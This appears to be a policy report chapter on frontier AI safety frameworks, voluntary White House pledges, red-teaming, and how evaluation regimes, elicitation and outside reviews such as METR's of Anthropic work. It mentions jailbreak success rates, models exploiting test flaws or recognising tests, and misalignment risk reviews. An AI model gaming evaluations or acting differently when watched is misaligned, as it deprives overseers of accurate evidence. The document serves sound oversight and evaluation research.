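Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies have an adoption problem in governance, where other industries have long had risk committees and auditors to copy. Copying can close that gap but not the one in risk analysis, where even the combined best practices reach only 39%, perhaps because good methods do not exist yet.

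Companies outside the leading five developers had the best score on 16 of the 65 criteria. G42 came third overall and was the only company with a dedicated risk committee among its managers. Stelling and colleagues, who did the grading, work at SaferAI, which had helped to write G42's framework. This may show that expert help makes a copied practice more substantial, but the graders were likely to approve of a document that reflected their own ideas. It is also easier for a company to make ambitious promises when its models are not yet dangerous enough to test them.

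In the frameworks' defence, they are new, while nuclear engineers and aviation regulators had decades to develop the practices that the criteria describe. Stelling and colleagues also point out that a company can use its framework for internal learning, in which case flexible wording is sensible. They scored only what companies commit to in writing, and a company may do more than that.

This defence is good if the documents are working notes, but it is weaker now that California can fine a company for breaking its own framework. Nobody can show that a company has broken a promise to do what it considers appropriate.

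### Promises kept in public

A voluntary pledge depends on reputation. A company that breaks a public promise should lose the trust of customers, staff and governments, so it keeps the promise even though no law requires it. Reputation works this way only if the promise is specific and outsiders can see whether the company has kept it.

Wang and three co-authors tested this on the pledges that companies made to the White House from 2023. They broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence that each of the sixteen signatories had met each indicator, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 company-indicator pairs. They agreed on 75.6%, and the whole team settled the rest.

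The average score was 53.3%, ranging from 83.3% for OpenAI to 13.3% for Apple, which had signed a year after the first companies. Companies scored lowest on the security of model weights, where Wang gives the average as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another. Only the lower figure fits the individual scores, because eleven companies scored zero and the other five met at most two of the three indicators, so the average cannot exceed 21%.

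The results on information sharing show how a company can adopt only the outward part of a pledge. All sixteen companies had joined a body for sharing information, because all belonged to a consortium run by the American AI Safety Institute. Only seven belonged to a body that demonstrably shared information about risks, and only two, OpenAI and Anthropic, had arrangements to share non-public information with the government.

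The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, and the eight that followed two months later averaged 44.6%. Wang suspects that the commitments fitted the first group's business better. Some later signatories do little model development of their own, so a promise to guard model weights hardly applied to them. Emulation would produce the same gap if the later companies cared more about being on the list than about adopting the practices.

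Some of the low scores may reflect secrecy, since the companies had agreed to publish information under only one of the eight commitments. When a pledge doesn't require publication, outsiders have little information for judging whether a company has kept it, which weakens the reputational pressure to comply.

### What a red team does

The first commitment was to "red-team" models. The term comes from military exercises in which one team plays the enemy, and in AI it means looking for a model's weaknesses by trying to make it do something harmful. The practice is easy to adopt because the term covers many activities, and a company that has done any one of them can say it red-teams its models. Employees or outside experts can do it. Stelling and colleagues distinguish structured red-teaming, which checks for known dangers, from open-ended red-teaming, which looks for unknown ones. Other red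 teams attack a model's safeguards to see whether they hold.

Wang split the commitment into internal red-teaming, external red-teaming, and coverage of all the risks the pledge listed, such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and effects on society. Only OpenAI and Anthropic met the third requirement.

Two red teams doing the same activity can report very different results if they allow different numbers of attempts. In the November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) wrote that skilled attackers could get past models' safeguards about half the time if they had ten attempts. If attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed, each has about a 6.7% chance of success, because 1 − 0.933¹⁰ is roughly 0.5.

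| Attempts allowed | Chance that the attacker gets through |
|---|---|
| 1 | 7% |
| 10 | 50% |
| 100 | 99.9% |

Real attempts are not independent, since an attacker learns from failures and some safeguards may never break. Still, one company could report that 7% of attacks succeeded and another that 50% did, even if their models were equally safe, because they allowed different numbers of attempts. A reader who saw only the words "red team" would not know which number to trust, or that the number of attempts mattered.

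There is a case for the broad label, because a developer of image generators needs different tests from a developer of coding agents, and a narrower term might have excluded one of them. The label also seems to have prompted some work. Wang cites a journalist's survey of the first signatories, a year after they signed, which found more progress on red-teaming than on sharing information. Critics can also hold companies to the text of a vague pledge, as Wang did. The White House's 2024 commitments on sexual images made without consent had some of the features that Wang recommends, which include precise wording, a clear target and a way for the public to check compliance.

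### Does a shallow copy deepen?

Whether hollow adoption matters depends partly on what happens next. A thin framework could lead to improvement by giving someone the job of maintaining it, outsiders a text to criticise, and developers a list of gaps to fill. It could also reduce the pressure for substantive change, the effect Pritchett and colleagues describe. Frameworks have now been revised enough times to provide some evidence.

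Two companies revised their safety frameworks while Stelling and colleagues were scoring them. xAI's draft of February 2025 committed the company to having outsiders test its safeguards and to notifying law enforcement immediately in some cases. The final version, from August, dropped the commitment to outside testing and said only that xAI "may" notify law enforcement. The draft also contained specific capability thresholds. Grok 4, which xAI released in July, exceeded the ones for hacking, and the final version no longer contained them.

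Google DeepMind's September 2025 revision is harder to judge. The previous version defined one threshold as AI speeding up AI research to, for example, twice the rate of 2020–2024, while the revision compared it only with "historical rates". The revision also replaced the names of the councils that review decisions with a reference to an appropriate governance function. But it added manipulation to the risks it covered, which made Google DeepMind the only company to cover all four risk areas that Stelling and colleagues looked for. They list only the changes that lowered a score, so their account of both companies omits any improvements. Google DeepMind's next revision, in April 2026, raised its security standard.

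OpenAI's first framework, in 2023, provided for a team to look for new kinds of risk, and no company's framework now commits to that. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause unilaterally, although it explained why at length and promised more reporting. The wording of frameworks has therefore loosened more often than it has tightened.

Developers seem to have done better in practice. Bengio and colleagues reported in their update that during 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each released models with stronger safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help someone make a biological weapon. The mechanism worked as its designers intended, since a test result triggered a safeguard that cost money. OpenAI's training pause in August 2026 followed the same pattern.

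In each of these cases, unlike in the revisions, a developer had a powerful model and evidence that it might be dangerous, so a missing safeguard could have hurt the company itself. Nothing comparable has happened at the companies with the thinnest frameworks. The record therefore supports a limited version of the optimist's view. A shallow framework can deepen when events or an outside authority make its gaps a threat to the company, but not simply because time passes. Without that pressure, companies have tended to make their promises vaguer.

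Law could put pressure on companies that have had no alarming test result. The EU's code of practice requires a developer to assign four responsibilities for severe risks: overseeing them, owning them, supporting and monitoring their management, and providing assurance that the management works. The developer must also give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) turns the duty to assign responsibilities into a detailed checklist. Governance is where the typical framework falls furthest short of the best existing practice, so companies have plenty to copy.

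Developers could also meet the checklist only on paper. The Commission has been able to inspect models since August 2026 (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*), but its evaluation unit had 36 staff when those powers began. A unit of that size can read every organisation chart, but it can probably check only at some developers whether the people listed have any authority.

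Stelling and colleagues kept their scoring method fixed so that others could repeat it. If the code is making the frameworks more thorough, scoring them again should show larger gains in governance at companies that signed it than at Meta, which refused and scored 15% in that area. Inspectors would still have to check whether the companies' practices had changed along with their documents.

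## What must travel for an evaluation regime to work

Inspectors who want to know whether a developer's practices match its documents eventually have to rely on tests of its models. An evaluation regime is the set of arrangements for those tests, from the terms of testers' access to a model to the decision based on their results. A few developers and governments have built parts of one, and others want to copy them. Newcomers can download some of what they need, but the rest depends on people, money or legal power.

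### The six parts of a regime

| Part | What a document can pass on | What a newcomer still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Access to the model | The terms of a contract or statute | Legal power over the developer, or its goodwill |
| Elicitation | Software, prompts and a protocol | Experienced staff and money for computing |
| Threat model | Most of the reasoning | Specialists in weapons or hacking, some with security clearance |
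| Threshold | The number | Knowledge of what the number means on a particular test |
| Independent testers | Rules on conflicts of interest | Income that doesn't come from the developer |
| Decision | The rule that a result triggers | An authority that can enforce it |

Testers can have different levels of access. They may send questions to a finished product like any customer, use a version without safeguards, or read the company's internal records. In EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Irene Solaiman, policy chief of Hugging Face, says that reproducing a test may even require the model's weights.

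A threat model describes who might do harm with a model, what steps they would have to take, and which of those steps they can't manage today. Testers use it to choose tasks. If amateur poisoners mostly fail because they can't work out what went wrong in the laboratory, a test of textbook knowledge measures the wrong thing. Companies can copy the general reasoning, but only specialists know which step is hardest, and they may have to keep that secret.

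A threshold such as 50% success means little to a regime that copies it without knowing the tasks, the number of attempts and the harness, which is the software that gives the model tools and manages its steps. Solaiman pointed out that a better harness could let a weaker model outperform a stronger one, so two regimes that use the same number may be applying quite different standards.

Rules on independence are also easy to write. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic requires, among other things, that evaluators hold no equity in the company they evaluate and do not depend on it financially. A government could copy these requirements, but it would then have to find someone else to pay the evaluators. Britain spends £66 million a year on AISI.

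If nobody has to act on a test's result, the test provides only information, though that can be enough to prompt change. METR (2026) found in May that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about models that automate research. METR then published an updated review that anticipated changes to the report, along with the original review and an explanation of how the two differed. The review led to a revised document, but getting a release delayed would have been a much harder test of the arrangement.

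### Sixty per cent or twenty

Elicitation is the part most likely to go missing without anyone noticing. Suppose that a safety framework requires stronger safeguards for any model that completes at least 50% of a set of hacking tasks. An expert team gets 60% from a model. A new team runs the same tasks on the same model and gets 20%. By the first result the developer has to add safeguards, and by the second it can release the model as it is. Both teams followed the rule and graded honestly. (All the scores in this example are invented.)

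The new team would not discover its mistake by running more tasks. With 100 tasks, its margin of error is about 8 percentage points, so it would report a score between 12% and 28% and conclude that the model is well below the threshold. With 1,000 tasks, the margin shrinks to about 2.5 points, and the team becomes more confident in the wrong answer. The margin accounts for luck, such as which tasks happened to be in the set, but not for the score a better-prepared team would have got from the model.

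The gap between the teams could come from the number of attempts, as it can with red teams. Suppose that the new team allowed one attempt at each task, while the experts allowed four and counted a task as solved if any attempt succeeded. If every attempt has an independent 20% chance of success, then

P(at least one success in four) = 1 − 0.8⁴ = 0.59

which is almost the experts' score. But if the model always solves the same fifth of the tasks and never solves the others, extra attempts add nothing, and the experts must have done something else, such as giving the model better tools.

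The right way to count depends on the threat model. A hacker can often try four times and will know at once when an attempt works, so the higher figure applies. Someone growing a pathogen may have no quick way to tell whether an attempt worked, and four attempts could take months.

The experts can make the opposite mistake. If they adjusted their prompts on the same tasks that they used for the final score, some of the 60% may come from prompts that happened to suit those tasks. The international network of institutes, now abbreviated to NAAIMES, warns against this in its first joint guidance, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), and calls it one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. It recommends dividing the tasks into three separate sets:

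- two to five tasks for getting to know the model
- 70–80% of the tasks for adjusting prompts and settings
- 20–30% for the final score, which nobody looks at until the adjusting is over

Holding back a quarter of the tasks for the final score protects against overfitting but makes the score noisier. With 100 tasks, about 25 remain for the final score. If the model solves 15 of them, it scores 60%, with a margin of about 19 points either way, so the experts can't be sure its true success rate is above 50%. To distinguish 60% from 50%, they would need about 92 tasks in the final set, or about 370 in all. NAAIMES notes that the percentages are a rule of thumb and that a team with many tasks needs a smaller share for adjustment. Realistic hacking tasks are also expensive to write.

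A new team can partly correct for its inexperience by testing an older model that the experts have already tested. If the experts got 40% from that model and the new team gets 16%, the new team is reaching about 40% of the expert score. Its equivalent of the 50% threshold is therefore 20%, which the model in the example just reaches. The correction is rough, because a newer model may respond to techniques that the new team doesn't know, so a cautious regulator would set the threshold below 20% and accept some false alarms. This approach costs much less than hiring the experts and requires only that they publish their scores on a model that others can still use.

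### Joint tests, guidance and tools

The institutes have tried to make their results comparable by testing models together. The network ran joint exercises in November 2024 and February 2025, followed by a third on AI agents, according to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*. The page lists participants from all ten members except the United States.

In the second exercise, Singapore, Japan and Britain led a test of how well models follow safety rules in different languages. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025) describes it as an attempt to build a shared method. A safeguard that works in English may fail in Swahili or Korean, so a team that tests only in English may pass a model that an equally skilled team elsewhere would fail.

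The third exercise covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cyberattacks. Singapore AISI's *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* reports that South Korea and Singapore gave agents multi-step customer service and office tasks and checked whether they could finish them without exposing sensitive data. The European Union's AI Office was one of three members that ran the cyber tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). Because agent testing was so new, the participants focused more on problems of method than on the models' scores.

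The July 2026 guidance builds on the members' work. Much of it is about why two competent teams can get different results from the same model.

| Why scores may differ | What the network advises |
|---|---|
| The teams used different prompts or reasoning settings | Record every version, including the ones they discarded |
| They allowed different numbers of attempts | Choose a way of counting that suits the purpose, and report it |
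| A hosting company served a compressed or misconfigured copy of the model | Compare early results with the developer's published scores |
| Only one team left the safeguards on | Record whether they were on, and why |
| The teams' graders used different standards | Use the same scoring rules, and check AI graders against human judgement |
| The model found the answers online or exploited a flaw in the test | Cut off internet access that the task doesn't need, and read transcripts |
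| The model behaved differently because it recognised a test | Report any sign of this, and don't treat silence as proof |

Comparing early results with the developer's scores catches broken copies of a model, but it can also falsely reassure a team. If the developer's elicitation was poor, a new team that matches the developer's score has repeated the mistake.

The guidance also leaves out much of what frontier testing requires. It covers only tests that a computer can grade and that someone else has already built. It excludes tests of agents, attacks on safeguards, studies of how much a model helps a person, and the interpretation of results. NAAIMES chose automated tests because new evaluators are likely to run them first. According to AISI, the members plan to address agents next.

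Tools are easier to pass on than judgement. Inspect, the free testing software from Britain's AISI, comes with many public benchmarks installed and handles logging and errors, so a new institute doesn't have to write these functions. AISI also released an Engineering Playbook in 2026. Both save a newcomer time and prevent some errors. The newcomer still has to work out why a model keeps failing a task and which approach to try next, and people mostly learn to do that by working with someone who already knows how.

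Staff exchanges would address this directly, but they are still an idea. When Britain and Canada renewed their partnership on AI security in October 2026, they committed to regular exchanges of information about evaluation methods, but they are only "exploring" staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations (Cabinet Office, *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership*, 2026). If the example above is realistic, a Canadian tester spending a few months in a British team could be more useful than another guidance document.

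### Who can test, and on what terms

| Arrangement | Who gets access | Can the developer refuse? |
|---|---|---|
| Britain's AISI | Government testers | Yes |
| American agreements with five companies | CAISI, the American institute | Yes, by not making an agreement |
| American scheme of June 2026 | The federal government | Yes |
| EU code of practice | Independent outside evaluators | Only under an exception, once the developer has signed the code |
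| Illinois SB 315, from January 2028 | An independent auditor | No, if the developer's revenue is above $500 million |
| METR's arrangement with Anthropic | Six METR employees | Yes, because Anthropic offered it voluntarily |

Most access to unreleased models is voluntary. Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that changing this in Britain would take legislation. AISI lost its early access for 17 days, which shows that a developer's goodwill is not enough to guarantee access when a stronger government objects. In the United States, CSIS reports that CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in 2026 to its existing ones with Anthropic and OpenAI, and the June scheme is voluntary too. CAISI's staff is too small to easily use all these agreements, whereas AISI has the staff but no legal right to access the models.

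The AI Act does not require outside evaluation, according to CSIS, but the EU's code of practice does, with two exceptions. A developer is exempt if its model is about as safe as, or safer than, one whose risks have already been assessed. It is also exempt if it searched early and could not find qualified evaluators, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

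Both exceptions are reasonable, and both depend on parts of a regime that can't be passed on in documents. The first relies on a good assessment of the earlier model. If a team had elicited a score of 20% from a model capable of 60%, later models could qualify for the exception on the basis of that low score. The second makes the duty depend on the supply of skilled testers. If the legislature of a country with no such testers copied the code word for word, the exception could apply to every developer.

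Illinois imposes the firmest duty, but a narrower one. Its auditors only check whether a company follows its own framework, so they could find a developer fully compliant if its framework sets the threshold at 50% and its staff honestly elicited a score of 20%. If the framework promises full elicitation, the auditor has more to check, but needs to know what full elicitation looks like.

Embedding evaluators inside a developer gives them the deepest access. EconoTimes reports that six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, with access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic compared the arrangement to resident bank examiners, who work inside the banks they oversee. Unlike bank examiners, who represent an authority with legal powers, METR's staff are there at Anthropic's invitation. Anthropic plans to propose by 15 December how governments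 could support embedded evaluators, including their funding and independence.

### What METR could and could not judge

METR reviewed two sections of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report and had very different access for each. The first review covered the danger that a model might act against its makers' wishes in a high-stakes setting, and the second covered the danger from models that automate AI research and development.

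| | Misalignment, 20 October | Automated R&D, 5 November |
|---|---|---|
| What METR saw | Anthropic's internal version of the report | The internal version and extensive other private data |
| Anthropic's control over publication | Could veto or redact, and did neither | Could redact private information |
| METR's view of the risk | Probably low | Low |
| Main reservation | The report could not confidently rule out misalignment | The models had plausibly crossed an early-warning threshold |

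In the first review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) could judge whether the report's evidence supported its conclusion. Their best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples in the internal version that Anthropic had kept out of the public one led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

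The reviewers could not judge anything the report left out. A reviewer who sees only a company's own account can find gaps in its argument but can't search the logs for an incident the account omits. Jurkovic and colleagues described the review as relatively lightweight.

This distinction matters if governments begin to rely on outside reviews. The October review is good evidence that Anthropic's argument had weaknesses, but weaker evidence that the risk was low, because METR had no independent way to establish the facts.

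METR had much better access for the second review. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed an early-warning threshold. They could not be more definite, partly because the evidence was ambiguous. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published the same day, reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about it. Even with good access, evaluators cannot determine whether a model has crossed a threshold if the threshold's wording allows either answer.

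The greater access also came with limits on what others could see. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. EconoTimes had reported in October that Anthropic could require redactions only in set categories, although it decided what belonged in them. In November METR described the right as covering any non-public information. METR could still share its main conclusions, disclose that there were redactions, and list which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

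METR knew more in November than in October, but outsiders could check less of what it knew, so they have to trust its judgement. That may be enough for a government that only wants to know whether a model is dangerous. It is much less useful to another developer that wants to learn how to measure the same risk, because the details it would need are often those a competitor would want.

### What to fix and what to leave to local choice

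A practice should be the same everywhere if differences would make results impossible to compare or rules impossible to enforce, but it can vary if differences would help testers find more dangers.

On that principle, scoring should be fixed. NAAIMES likewise advises testers to grade outputs by the same standards in every case, but to let prompts and settings vary if the aim is to find out what a model can do. Records should also be uniform and include the model's exact version, the number of attempts, the harness, and whether the safeguards were on. Without these records, nobody could tell why one team got 60% and another 20%.

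Three other parts need a fixed minimum. Testers should have enough access to try a model without its safeguards, they should have no stake in the developer's success, and a named person or body should have to respond to their findings by a set date. Each government could meet these minimums in its own way, such as by passing a law or making them a condition of buying AI for public services.

Threat models should vary, because countries differ in their languages, hospitals, banks and enemies. Elicitation methods should also vary, because testers who try different things will find different abilities. A model's abilities depend on the best method an attacker might use, so a regulator should give the most weight to the highest credible score, which in the example is the experts' 60% rather than the new team's 20%.

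But the highest score can be a fluke. Suppose ten teams each run 100 tasks on a model whose true score is 45%. Each team has about an 18% chance of scoring 50% or more, so the chance that at least one does is about 87%. A second run on fresh tasks is an easy safeguard, because a team that reached 50% by luck would do so again only about 18% of the time.

The hardest part to settle is how much of the threshold must be shared. Governments could agree on the ability that matters, such as enabling a novice to break into a hospital's network, and let each team decide what score on its own test shows that ability. But it can be hard to tell whether a model has crossed a threshold defined in words. Anthropic, for example, found its biology results too ambiguous to settle the question for one of its models. Each team would therefore have to publish its chosen score and the reasons for it, and revise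 the score when harnesses improve.

### Many testers or shared results

Ten governments could each build an institute like Britain's AISI, or a few could test models and the rest could accept their results. At AISI's present budget, ten institutes would cost £660 million a year, and they would compete for the same small pool of testers. A developer would also have to prepare access for ten teams in the few weeks before a release.

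Mutual recognition means that governments accept each other's test results, as many already do for the safety of machinery or medicines. This avoids duplicated testing. Japan was heading in this direction in 2024, when its institute planned to rely on evaluations from abroad. Britain and Canada now want interoperable standards "to enable recognition" of good security practices, according to the Cabinet Office, but their announcement contains nothing about accepting each other's test results. Cavanaugh and Camilleri make a narrower proposal, that Britain's national accreditation service certify private testing firms. Certification makes it easier for a government to trust a tester, although a certificate from last year can't show how well the firm elicited the capabilities of this month's model.

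A country that recognises another's tests also comes to depend on them. One that relied on British tests would have lost them when Britain lost its access. It would also have to accept Britain's judgement of which dangers matter.

It seems best to have a few full institutes and a small team in every other country that wants a say. Each small team would test in local languages, read the institutes' logs, rerun a sample of their tasks and ask about any differences in the results. If the results matched, its government could recognise the institutes' other findings. This would probably cost a small fraction of what Britain spends, though nobody has yet tried it on a frontier model. The government would still need an agreement giving its team access to the model and the logs, and developers would have little commercial reason to offer one to a small market.

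### The case against a uniform regime

If every institute learns from the same guidance, runs the same software and recognises the same results, they will also make the same mistakes. If three testers each have a 20% chance of missing a dangerous ability, and their mistakes are unrelated, the chance that all three miss it is 0.8%. But if they all use the same method, and there is a 10% chance that the method can't detect the ability at all, the chance that all three miss it rises to about 10%, even though each tester's overall chance of missing it is still 20%. Adding thirty more testers would not bring it below 10%.

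The present regime could easily have such blind spots. New evaluators who follow the July guidance will start with automated tests of models and may stop there, even though many of the worst incidents of 2026 involved agents. NAAIMES warns that automation pushes testers towards abilities a machine can score. Popular benchmarks also become less reliable as more people use them, because developers may train on the questions, deliberately or not. An institute that uses Inspect's installed benchmarks because everyone else does will be among the last to notice that they have become less reliable. State legislators made a similar mistake when they copied a single computation threshold, which left small, powerful models uncovered.

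The objection is much stronger against uniform methods than against uniform records. Testers who report their settings in the same format can still use quite different methods, and the common format makes it easier to see when a method has missed something. Regulators could encourage variety by setting aside part of each testing budget for methods that no other institute uses, and by keeping some tasks private. Results from the private tasks could not be compared with anyone else's, but a regime that used only comparable tests would miss whatever those tests can't detect.

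### What to publish

*What information should AI evaluators share?*, a paper by Canada's institute on the site of the country's industry department (ISED), advises evaluators to share enough for others to understand a result, trust it and use it responsibly. A score alone isn't enough for any of these. A newcomer learns most from the work around the score, including how many attempts the team allowed, how many hours it spent, what it tried without success, and how much the score rose with each change. If a team raised its score from 20% to 60% and published the steps, the next team might be able to start above 20%.

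Disagreements are even more useful, because they show which testing choices affect the results. When two institutes get different scores for the same model, they could publish both scores and the cause of the difference, even if this makes one of them look less competent. An institute that worries about its reputation will want to resolve the difference privately first. Joint exercises help because participants have agreed in advance that the purpose is to find differences.

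Some details should stay secret, such as full transcripts of a successful attack. In the October and November reviews, METR handled such details in a way that other evaluators can copy with very little effort. It stated what it had seen, what the developer could veto or redact, whether the developer had done so, and whether the conclusions depended on the missing material. Evaluators could also report what the developer or government did after reading the result. Few do this now, and without it outsiders can learn how to run a test but not whether running one made any difference.
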